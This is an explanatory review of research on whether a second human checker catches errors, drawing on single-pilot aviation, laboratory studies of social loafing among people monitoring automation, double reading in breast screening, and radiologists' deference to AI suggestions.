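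In a NASA study, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared airline pilots flying alone with two-pilot crews in a realistic simulator, both on normal flights and when aircraft systems failed. Flying alone significantly increased workload, and pilots rated safety and performance as significantly worse. The lone pilots still overcame every failure. The experiment is better evidence about sharing work in a crisis than about whether a second pilot notices that the automation is wrong.

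EASA's contractors came closer to testing the cross-check. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe a simulated medical emergency in which a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots corrected the mistake after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is only one case, and the error was the pilot's rather than the automation's, but a colleague who had taken no part in the original decision helped correct it.

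Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that solo cruising is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA reached a similar view, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that it wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends any change. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed the decision from 2027.

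In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the FAA cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. By October the agency's head was open to other ways of allowing solo flights, according to Daleo (2026) in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*. Poor training among solo pilots is a reason to enforce the training rules, but we can learn little from it about how much a second pilot catches.

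Much of the case for a second pilot is unrelated to automation bias. A second pilot can talk to controllers while the first handles a fault, and can land the aircraft if the first collapses. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and they found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as reliably. A resting pilot is a poor substitute because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

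A low catch rate can also matter a great deal. If the second pilot corrects 11% of deviations, removing that pilot would leave about an eighth more deviations uncorrected, even if the remaining pilot made no more errors. The extra deviations would probably be worse than average, since pilots are more likely to challenge errors that look dangerous. But a pilot who knows that nobody else is watching may check more carefully, and the cruise is quieter than the climb or descent. Berman had no solo flights for comparison, so we cannot tell from his figures which effect is larger.

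EASA requires proof that solo flying is at least as safe as flying with two pilots, so the null result from the student experiment is not enough to justify removing the second pilot. A decision to keep two pilots also would not show that they protect each other well against automation errors.

Manufacturers could replace part of the cross-check with software. Rutten and colleagues think this could work for some predictable tasks but not for every decision. For example, a program could easily catch a pilot's mistake in typing the altitude. To catch an autopilot error, it would need separate sensors or data, because a checker that relies on the same faulty altitude reading would miss the error too.

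## Berlin experiments on two people monitoring the same automation

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have used a task that records what each person checks, because participants must click on a reading before they can see it. The cockpit observations and the NASA experiment with student pairs did not record this.

### A chemical plant with hidden readings

In the version Cymek and colleagues used in 2016, the participant does three jobs at a computer that simulate work in the control room of a chemical plant. The first is to order chemicals, for which the participant has ten seconds to subtract one number from another in their head. The second is to drain and refill two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order. The third is to monitor an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers.

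For each chamber, the screen shows the automation's diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. The raw data stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. A full check takes two clicks, because two readings define each possible state. A participant who finds a wrong diagnosis should switch that chamber to manual control. If the participant does nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappears and another soon follows. Each click adds three seconds. Skipping the check leaves more time for the other two jobs and usually does no harm, because the automation is nearly always right.

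Two experiments, one by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and one with 46 participants by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 2013), found that people who believed a partner was monitoring the same automation checked it less than people working alone and were more likely to miss its failures. But the people working alone did so well that a pair had little room to do better, so neither experiment could show whether adding a second person was worthwhile.

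### Pairs against individuals

In the 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, 35 of them students, each monitor 144 chambers over about 48 minutes, either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner met them beforehand and learned that they would share responsibility for the monitoring but each do the other two jobs alone. Partners sat at neighbouring computers, separated by a partition, and were told not to talk. The experimenters said that they would evaluate only the team's performance, and that an error found by either partner would count for both.

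The experimenters had warned participants that the automation might fail, but it never did. The results therefore show how much people checked, which is not quite the same as how many errors they would have caught.

| | Chambers fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 |
| One person with a partner | 84.6 |
| Pair, counting a check by either | 125.0 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate | 137 |
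| Two independent people at the partnered rate | 119 |

People with a partner checked a quarter fewer chambers than people working alone (p = .03). The pairs' combined coverage was not significantly higher than that of one person (p = .18).

The last two rows come from the multiplication rule for independent reviewers. Someone working alone skipped 22% of the chambers. If two people each skipped 22% independently, both would skip the same chamber just under 5% of the time, and 137 chambers would get at least one check. A second person should therefore have added about 25 checked chambers but added only 13, about half the expected gain.

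Reduced effort accounts for all of that loss. Two people checking independently at the partnered rate would have covered 119 chambers. The real pairs covered slightly more, probably because careful people happened to have less careful partners. So there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same chambers. In the earlier formula for joint misses, having a partner raised each person's miss rate but not the correlation between their misses. The setting favoured independence, though, because the partners could not communicate and the automation never misled both of them at once.

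Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data are too sparse to establish this, although the evidence that individuals slackened is stronger. Based on the reported statistics, the gain of 13 chambers has a 95% margin of about 19 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 31, a range that includes the full 25 expected from independent checkers. The true range is probably wider, because the analysis appears to have counted each pair's score twice, once for each member.

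The trend over time is more worrying. Pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more, perhaps because practice made their other tasks easier. People with a partner gradually checked less. Pairs had almost no advantage for most of the rest of the session.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

Participants who know that only the team's result counts may see little point in working hard, since nobody will find out who did the checking. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that tested whether individual feedback would help. As before, some people worked alone and others with a partner, but this time the automation sometimes failed. Some partnered participants heard that only team performance would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the session.

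People with a partner who did not expect individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Partnered people who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, so pairs outperformed individuals. Manzey and colleagues had already found in 2013 that expecting feedback reduced loafing.

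A pair can still outperform a lone operator even if each partner finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone. If lone operators would find 60% of failures, each partner would find 45%, and two independent partners would together find 70%. The advantage disappears only if lone operators would find about 89%. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the advantage among people who are already good at the job, because they leave few misses for a partner to catch. If the lone participants found fewer than 89%, then either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the pairs' remaining advantage.

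Individual feedback may have worked in these experiments by restoring a sense of responsibility that sharing the job had weakened. If so, it would do little for someone who works alone. That could explain why Mosier and colleagues had earlier found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to airline pilots, who flew alone and were already plainly responsible for any error.

### Checking one after the other

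Partners in those experiments monitored the automation at the same time, whereas an office reviewer usually receives work that someone else has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments, published in 2022, in which Cymek and Manzey studied this sequential arrangement. Participants again did three jobs at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. They did these checks either alone or as the first or second of two checkers. In one experiment, second checkers could not see the first checker's verdicts. In the other, they saw verdicts that were almost always right.

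Blinded checkers worked as hard as people working alone, whether they came first or second. Second checkers who saw the first checker's verdicts did much less checking and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into their other jobs, so their behaviour is hard to explain as a sensible way to manage a heavy workload. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

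The colleague whose verdicts participants could see was nearly perfect, which may matter as much as being able to see the verdicts. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people checked a document for errors after someone else had done so. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. People may work harder to make up for a poor colleague. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes a study by Marold in which people monitored automation more carefully after hearing that their partner might not do their share.

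Bertović's own experiments support the same conclusion. Participants, mostly trainees in industrial materials testing, looked for signs of flaws in ultrasound images of copper parts for nuclear waste canisters. In the first experiment, 29 people did the job once alone and once believing that a colleague would check their work, and did equally well both times. In the second, 55 people checked a fictitious colleague's report containing 13 errors. Bertović told some of them that this colleague had years of experience, expecting them to check less carefully, but it made no difference. Participants could see the mistakes, and most rated their own work as better. They corrected many of the missed flaws and false alarms but ended up with as many measurement errors as the colleague had made. Nobody in the second experiment worked alone for comparison, so it can't show whether these checkers worked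 harder than usual.

A common explanation for these findings is that people make an effort when they expect it to affect the result. A second checker who keeps finding that the first was right has little reason to continue. But this does not explain why the partners in the 2016 study made less effort, since they could not see each other's results either. Being the designated second checker may make people feel more responsible than sharing a screen does, but this is a guess because the two arrangements were tested in different experiments.

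In 2024 Cymek tested whether the results would hold when people had only one job to do. Participants looked for the letter E among similar-looking Fs in blurred images that resembled mammograms. They moved the mouse over each image to sharpen it, so the computer could record how much they inspected and for how long. A tenth of the 320 images contained a target. In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. In the second experiment, they saw marks supposedly made by their partner, which were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped appearing although there were still targets to find.

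| Targets found, out of nine | Blinded experiment | Marks shown earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| Pair | 6.38 | 6.06 |

The left column gives averages over the four quarters of the session, and the right column covers only the last quarter, when no marks appeared. Pairs did far better than individuals in both experiments. The blinded pairs found 71% of the targets, close to the 73% expected if two people with their individual success rates had searched independently. By the earlier formula, the correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. The pairs also raised more false alarms, but these were rare, at three per pair over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

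Second inspectors who had seen marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image. This was significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent, but not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. Cymek therefore found no clear loafing in either experiment, and suggests that the heavier workload in the chemical plant had encouraged loafing there. But each group had only about 20 people, which was enough to detect large differences but not moderate ones.

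The result for visible marks probably overstates what such pairs would achieve in practice. The marks came from a script instead of the real first inspector, so the pair's score in the last quarter combined two people who had not seen each other's work on those images. The score reflects how well people search after working with a reliable partner, but not what happens when a second inspector sees the first inspector's actual mistakes. The result could instead understate what pairs would achieve, because the real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a second inspector who noticed this might have searched harder.

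### A robot as the first inspector

The letter search involved no automation. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch used a robot arm called Panda as the first inspector. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, again by moving the mouse to sharpen each part. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which Panda had supposedly marked the defects, but the researchers had prepared the marks and the robot only moved as if it were inspecting the boards. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but omitted five defects in the last 80.

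People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, a miss rate of 15%, while people working with the robot found 3.30, a miss rate of 34%. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07.

The two groups inspected about the same area of each board, took about the same time, and reported similar levels of effort and feelings of responsibility. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that people with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, click counts in the chemical-plant experiments may overstate how much people really checked and understate the effect of having a partner.

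It is less certain that this was social loafing. People working with the robot had gone 240 images without coming across a defect it had not marked, so they had good reason to stop expecting one. By then, the people working alone had also had 72 defects to practise on. Marks from ordinary software that nobody thought of as a teammate could have produced the same result. *Idle Minds* (2025), a series of experiments on teams that include AI, found that the AI's effect on loafing varied with how strongly people perceived its presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge.

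As in the NASA experiments, removing the automation would not have helped. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole session, which is equivalent to roughly 19 of the 24 in the last 80 images. The robot marked 19 of those 24, and the people working with it found an average of 3.3 more. If they left its correct marks in place, about 22 defects were marked in total, even in the part of the session designed to expose their mistakes.

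The result complicates individual feedback as a remedy. An employer could easily log which readings or documents each reviewer opened, but people who know about the log might open everything and take in very little. If the feedback were about errors caught, it would be harder to do well without paying attention, but someone would have to know where the errors are. Cymek describes how airport scanners insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage to help screeners detect the rare real ones. An organisation could similarly plant known errors in the work that two people check and tell each of them how many they caught.

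### Students, strangers and short sessions

Most of these participants were students who had never done the task, and none of the sessions lasted a full working day. The robot experiment took about 90 minutes, and the 2016 experiment about half that. Onnasch expects more loafing on real shifts and says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that motivation tends to fall much further when work is routine and people receive little feedback. People in a laboratory also know someone is studying them, which probably makes them try harder.

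But real colleagues may also have reasons to try harder than strangers do. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* describes laboratory and field studies in which working in a group increased motivation, especially when people felt that others depended on them. This may apply better to a surgical team than to two people watching automation that rarely fails, since neither is likely to feel indispensable. Without field measurements of the same task, we can't tell whether the loss in a real control room would be larger or smaller than the 25% found in the laboratory.

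The ban on talking is another important difference from most workplaces. The partners in the 2016 experiment made 169 full checks between them, more than enough for all 144 chambers, but they both checked about 44 chambers and left 19 without a full check. If they had been allowed to talk, they could have agreed to take alternate chambers and covered every one with less work. However, each chamber would then have had only one checker, and nobody would have caught that person's mistakes.

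## Two radiologists reading the same mammogram

Breast screening provides far more data on second reviewers than aviation or the laboratory. Two people judge each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), a database records both decisions, and follow-up shows which women had cancer. The studies of human double reading involve no algorithm that could mislead both readers at once, so they show how independent two experts can be without that shared source of error.

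The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) recommend two readers over one, but only conditionally, because most of the evidence dates from when mammograms were on film. In the United States, one reader is the norm. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes the English system, in which each reader is a radiologist or another trained specialist who examines at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. If the two readers agree on whether to recall a woman for further tests, their decision usually stands. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied the data, 13 used a third reader to arbitrate and 33 used a group.

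### What the second reader adds

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed the records of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected, only the second reader had spotted 627, or 8.9%. Arbitration kept this from causing extra recalls:

| | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| First reader's decisions alone | 38,295 (4.8%) |
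| Either reader's decision | 49,857 (6.2%) |
| After arbitration | 32,863 (4.1%) |

As in the earlier comparison of decision rules, two readers with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women (about 5,400 fewer here) than the first reader alone. But the net gain must be somewhat less than 627 cancers, because arbitration sometimes overrules a first reader who was right.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied a Dutch programme in which a recall by either reader was final, without arbitration. Among 99,013 screens, the first readers' decisions led to 2,928 recalls, which detected 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, added 612 recalls, which detected another 82 cancers. About one in seven of the extra recalls revealed a cancer, compared with one in five of the first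 readers' recalls.

The extra cancers tend to be less dangerous. In England, the invasive cancers that only the second reader spotted averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and tended to be of lower grade, meaning the cells looked less aggressive. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of the extra cancers and 22.0% of the others. In the Dutch data, 59% of the second readers' extra invasive cancers were in the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first readers'. There was no significant difference in size, but the Dutch data include only 61 extra invasive cancers.

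One would expect this if first readers mostly miss faint signs. It makes the benefit harder to judge, because finding a small cancer early may save a life, but some small cancers would never have caused harm, and treating those only hurts the patient. The European Commission's reviewers found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer.

These comparisons are also limited because the "single reader" is a first reader who knew that a colleague would also look. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they were reading alone. If they would be more careful, the second reader's true contribution is smaller than 82 cancers. In Cymek and Manzey's laboratory version of sequential checking, people who went first worked as hard as people working alone, but nobody has shown this for screening radiologists.

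### When the second reader can see the first decision

The English screening software can hide the first reader's decision by showing only the word "Entered". Centres differ in whether they use this option. Cooper and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded second readings for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, with the second reader blinded for 34% of them. They estimated how often the second reader would recall a woman of average age at her first screen, allowing for differences between readers and between centres:

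| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls if unblinded | Second reader recalls if blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Second readers therefore deferred to a colleague's recall but apparently not to an all-clear. The effect is modest, matching what we would see if unblinded readers copied the first reader's recall in about 16% of cases and judged the rest independently.

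This affects false alarms and missed cancers differently. If the first reader recalls a healthy woman and the second reader disagrees, the case goes to arbitration, which may well spare her the tests. If the second reader goes along with the recall, the case usually bypasses arbitration and she comes back for tests she doesn't need. The raw disagreement rates suggest that about 2,200 of the 39,407 women recalled by the first reader in the unblinded group would have gone to arbitration if the second reader had been blinded.

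When the first reader misses a cancer, seeing "no recall" does not seem to make the second reader less likely to disagree. An unblinded second reader may therefore catch about as many missed cancers as a blinded one. The evidence for this is less direct than it looks, because nearly all the women whom first readers pass are healthy, so catching slightly fewer cancers would hardly change the 2.3%.

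Deferring to a recall can help when the recall is right. In England, where agreement between the two readers is usually final, a second reader who defers to a correct recall can stop arbitration from dismissing it. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway, where readers meet to discuss every case that either has flagged. Of the 911 women whose cancer was found between screens, 117 had been discussed at such a meeting and not recalled. A more deferential second reader would not have prevented those mistakes, because Norwegian readers discuss a case even when both have flagged it.

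One plausible reason that second readers defer to a recall but not to an all-clear is that first readers pass about 95% of women. An all-clear therefore gives the second reader almost no new information, while a recall is rare and suggests that there is something to find. Readers may also feel that it is riskier to dismiss a colleague's suspicion of cancer than to agree with it. Cooper and colleagues could not test either explanation because they had no record of how second readers used the first reader's decision.

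Overall, blinding the second reader appeared to have a small benefit, with about two fewer needless recalls per 1,000 women. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. The positive predictive value, or the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. The share of women whose cancer was detected at screening did not clearly differ (0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without). Of all cancers found at screening or within the next three years, the share that screening caught was also similar (82.4% and 82.6%).

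Even the lower recall rate among blinded second readers may not be due to blinding. First readers decide before second readers do, so the second decision cannot influence them, but they too recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). That gap is more than half as large as the gap for second readers. Centres that blind their readers may have more experienced staff or different patients. First readers might also behave differently if they know that a colleague will see their decision. When Cooper and colleagues looked only at the six centres that used both methods, blinding was still associated with fewer recalls, which suggests that differences between centres do not explain everything.

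The evidence of deference is harder to explain away. Second readers at the blinded centres agreed with first readers' recalls less often. If first readers there recalled fewer women because they were more selective, their recalls should have been the clearer cases, and second readers should have agreed with them more often.

### Why blinding had a different effect in the Netherlands

A Dutch screening region ran a better-controlled comparison between 2009 and 2011 (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*). It alternated monthly between blinded reading (44,491 screens) and unblinded reading (42,996 screens). Both groups came from the same programme, so differences between centres could not have produced the result. As in Coolen's study, any disagreement led to a recall.

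Blinding raised the programme's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, from 76% to 83%, according to Cooper and colleagues' summary of the results. Cancers emerging between screens fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000, while recalls rose from 2.9% to 3.3%. More healthy women had biopsies as a result. Weber and colleagues found that needle biopsies with a benign result rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens for ultrasound-guided biopsies and from 4.7 to 5.9 for X-ray-guided ones.

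Blinding was associated with fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands, partly because the rules for disagreements differed. Blinded readers disagree more often. In England, a woman whose readers disagree may still avoid recall, but in the Dutch study every such woman was recalled.

Under the Dutch rule, the first reader's recall was final, so a second reader who copied it changed nothing. Unless the first readers behaved differently in blinded months, blinding could only have mattered for women whom the first reader had not recalled. The Dutch results therefore imply that unblinded second readers deferred to an all-clear, which English readers did not seem to do. One possible reason is that disagreeing was a bigger step in the Dutch study, where it sent the woman to hospital against a colleague's judgement. An English reader who disagrees only asks for another opinion. This explanation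 is a guess, and chance may also have enlarged the Dutch difference, since the number of cancers found at screening did not differ significantly.

The Dutch researchers later asked third readers to arbitrate the disagreements in a slightly smaller set of screens, after the women had received their care. Arbitration would have cut recalls under blinded reading from 3.4% to 2.2%, but it would also have cut sensitivity from 83% to 76%, the same as unblinded reading without arbitration. The arbitrators would have dismissed most of the extra cancers that blinded reading had detected. They might have been more cautious if their decisions had affected patients' care, but a programme that blinds its readers to catch more cancers also needs to check what its arbitrators dismiss.

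### Deference to experienced colleagues

In Scotland, the second reader initially can't see the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms that 11 readers had judged in various pairs. Agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two (the correlation between agreement and the second reader's lead in years of experience was −0.40).

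Some pairs might agree more because they are alike in skill or habits. To test for this, de Vries and colleagues compared the same partners in both orders. If neither reader influenced the other, it should not matter who went first, but it did for four of the ten readers they could test. The database did not record who had looked at the first opinion, so the researchers inferred deference from the pattern of agreement.

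Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is also misleading when recalls are rare, as Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) show in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. Kappa is meant to remove chance agreement. English readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, yet kappa was about 0.62 for both. Some of the variation in kappa between Scottish pairs could therefore reflect how often their members recall women.

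The Scottish result differs from Bertović's experiment, in which telling people that a fictitious colleague had years of experience did not make them check less carefully. Screening readers know their colleagues and have had years to learn whose judgement to trust. Deferring to a better reader may be sensible in an individual case, but a junior second reader then helps least when the senior first reader is wrong.

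Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but with 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs, or about nine each, the study could hardly have detected a difference. An increase in agreement from a kappa of 0.4 to 0.8 meant 36 fewer arbitrations per 1,000 women, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

### Cancers that both blinded readers miss

Even two blinded readers can miss the same faint cancer. Quinn and colleagues provide figures for estimating how often this happens. They used records from the same trial as Taylor-Phillips and Cooper to study 401,682 English women whose second reader was blinded. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6,856 of these women at that screen, at the next one, or in between. Both readers had flagged 3,251 of the women with cancer, only the first had flagged 262, only the second had flagged 418, and neither had flagged 2,925.

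Many of the 2,925 had no visible cancer at the time, so they shouldn't all count as misses. But we can estimate how many visible cancers both readers would miss if they were independent. Second readers failed to flag 262 (7.5%) of the 3,513 women whom first readers had flagged. If second readers also missed 7.5% of the visible cancers that first readers had missed, the 418 they caught would be the other 92.5%, and both readers would have missed only about 34.

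The true number is probably several times higher. The group included 813 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screens. In Norway, both readers had passed 81% of the women with such cancers. The same rate here would give about 650. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the cancer could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. That suggests both English readers missed about 150 visible cancers.

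| What counts as a miss by both readers | Cancers missed by both | Share of first reader's misses that the second caught | Correlation between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number expected from independent readers | 34 | 92% | 0 |
| Interval cancers visible in hindsight | about 150 | 74% | 0.2 |
| All interval cancers that both passed | about 650 | 39% | 0.6 |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, though a rough one. It may be too pessimistic, because a cancer is much easier to see for someone who knows where it later appeared, or too optimistic, because it leaves out cancers found at the next screen, some of which were probably already visible. In Coolen and colleagues' Dutch data, first readers missed 250 of the cancers diagnosed within about two years, and second readers caught 82 of them, or 33%, which is close to the bottom row.

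On the middle estimate, both readers missed about 116 more cancers than they would have if their misses were independent. The second readers flagged 418 cancers that the first readers had missed, so double reading is worthwhile for finding cancers even though the readers' misses are correlated. But multiplying their miss rates would seriously underestimate the number of cancers missed by both, giving less than a quarter of the likely total.

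Who does the second reading may matter more than whether they are blinded to the first. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) studied eight Dutch radiologists who read film mammograms. Second readers could see the first opinion but tried not to look. Individual radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 52% to 75%. Adding a second reader raised average sensitivity from 64% to 69% by finding 37 more cancers, 25 of which were found by two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging.

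## Radiologists who see an algorithm's reading before giving their own

Software was first used in breast screening to prompt a single reader. Computer-aided detection marked suspicious areas on the mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether to act on them. Double reading takes twice as much of radiologists' time, so researchers asked whether one reader with this software could do as well as two without it.

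CADET II, a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, compared double reading with one reader using detection software, on film mammograms from three English centres. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that it enrolled 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both ways. Of the 227 cancers that either method found, double reading found 199 and one reader with the software found 198. These totals imply that both methods found 170, double reading alone found 29, and the reader with software alone found 28. Recalls were slightly higher with the software (3.9% against 3.4%). According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008), an American study the year before had found that the software made radiologists less accurate by adding false alarms, with no significant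 gain in cancers found.

CADET II suggests that a prompt can help a radiologist about as much as a second reader does, on average. But the average doesn't show what a radiologist does when the prompt is wrong or missing, which is when a second human would need to help.

### How often radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

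| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the algorithm's suggestion was wrong. There were only five radiologists in this group.

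The table overstates the harm because it compares different mammograms instead of the same ones with and without advice. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. The radiologists also had to pick the exact category, and a rating that is one step off doesn't necessarily change a woman's care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40.

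AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten screening readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial algorithm. The set included 14 cancers that the algorithm had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% without the algorithm to 39% with it, and the extra misses were omission errors.

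Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the algorithm missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the algorithm and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with it. These differences are far smaller than the fall in sensitivity. Much like the people who inspected circuit boards after a robot, the readers seem to have kept looking but got less information from what they saw.

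Surprisingly, readers did better with the algorithm on healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without it. The algorithm showed a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one such case, the marks scored between 10% and 35%, and the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six without the algorithm to two with it.

In an Italian experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, forming their own opinion first made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed an algorithm's wrong ratings. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the algorithm's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the images, and changed their own rating to match it in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

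Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the algorithm cut both figures by about half. However, the heatmap session came last, after the readers had seen the same examinations twice. The heatmaps may also not have matched the altered ratings, which would have revealed the errors. Dratsch's radiologists also had a heatmap, and it did not protect them.

Experience protects readers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the software and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times.

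### A second reader after an algorithm or a colleague

Those experiments do not show whether radiologists defer to a machine more than to a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the algorithm.

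Four radiologists acted as second readers, and each examined all 220 women. For each woman, the first reading was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or one of five other radiologists. A separate randomization decided whether the second reader was told the source. The first reader's findings always appeared as plain boxes around suspicious areas. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add to them, and made the final decision.

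| First reader | Cancers found: first reading | Cancers found: final decision | Healthy breasts cleared: first reading | Healthy breasts cleared: final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Algorithm | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The paper's abstract presents the final figures in the bottom row as the algorithm's own. Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the algorithm read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The researchers had set the algorithm to find about as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. Second readers removed many of these, but not enough to make up the difference.

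The comparison changes when the correctness of the first reading is held constant. Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were then about twice as high after a reading by the algorithm as after one by a radiologist. This suggests that the second readers did not defer to the algorithm more than to a colleague, and may have deferred less.

The advantage came mainly from false alarms, and more cancers were caught when a radiologist read first. The algorithm and the radiologists found almost the same share of cancers by themselves. Second readers raised that share by about six percentage points after a radiologist but by less than two after the algorithm. The difference is due to 13 occasions on which a second reader dismissed a cancer that the algorithm had correctly marked. Second readers never dismissed a radiologist's correct finding. Without those 13 dismissals,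 about 92% of cancers would have been caught with the algorithm first, slightly more than with a radiologist first.

Second readers also corrected errors more often when they were told whether a radiologist or the algorithm had read the case first. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when told and 13.6% when not. These figures combine both kinds of first reading, so they don't show that a warning about AI in particular makes people more careful. The percentages appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct. Second readers corrected 48% of the errors overall (193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers).

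### Why the two results differ

The findings of Dratsch and Sossavi can be reconciled, since radiologists may well defer heavily to both machine and human advisers. Dratsch measured how often radiologists went wrong after bad advice from a machine, with no human adviser for comparison. Sossavi compared the two advisers, and her second readers still let through about half of the false alarms they were shown. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

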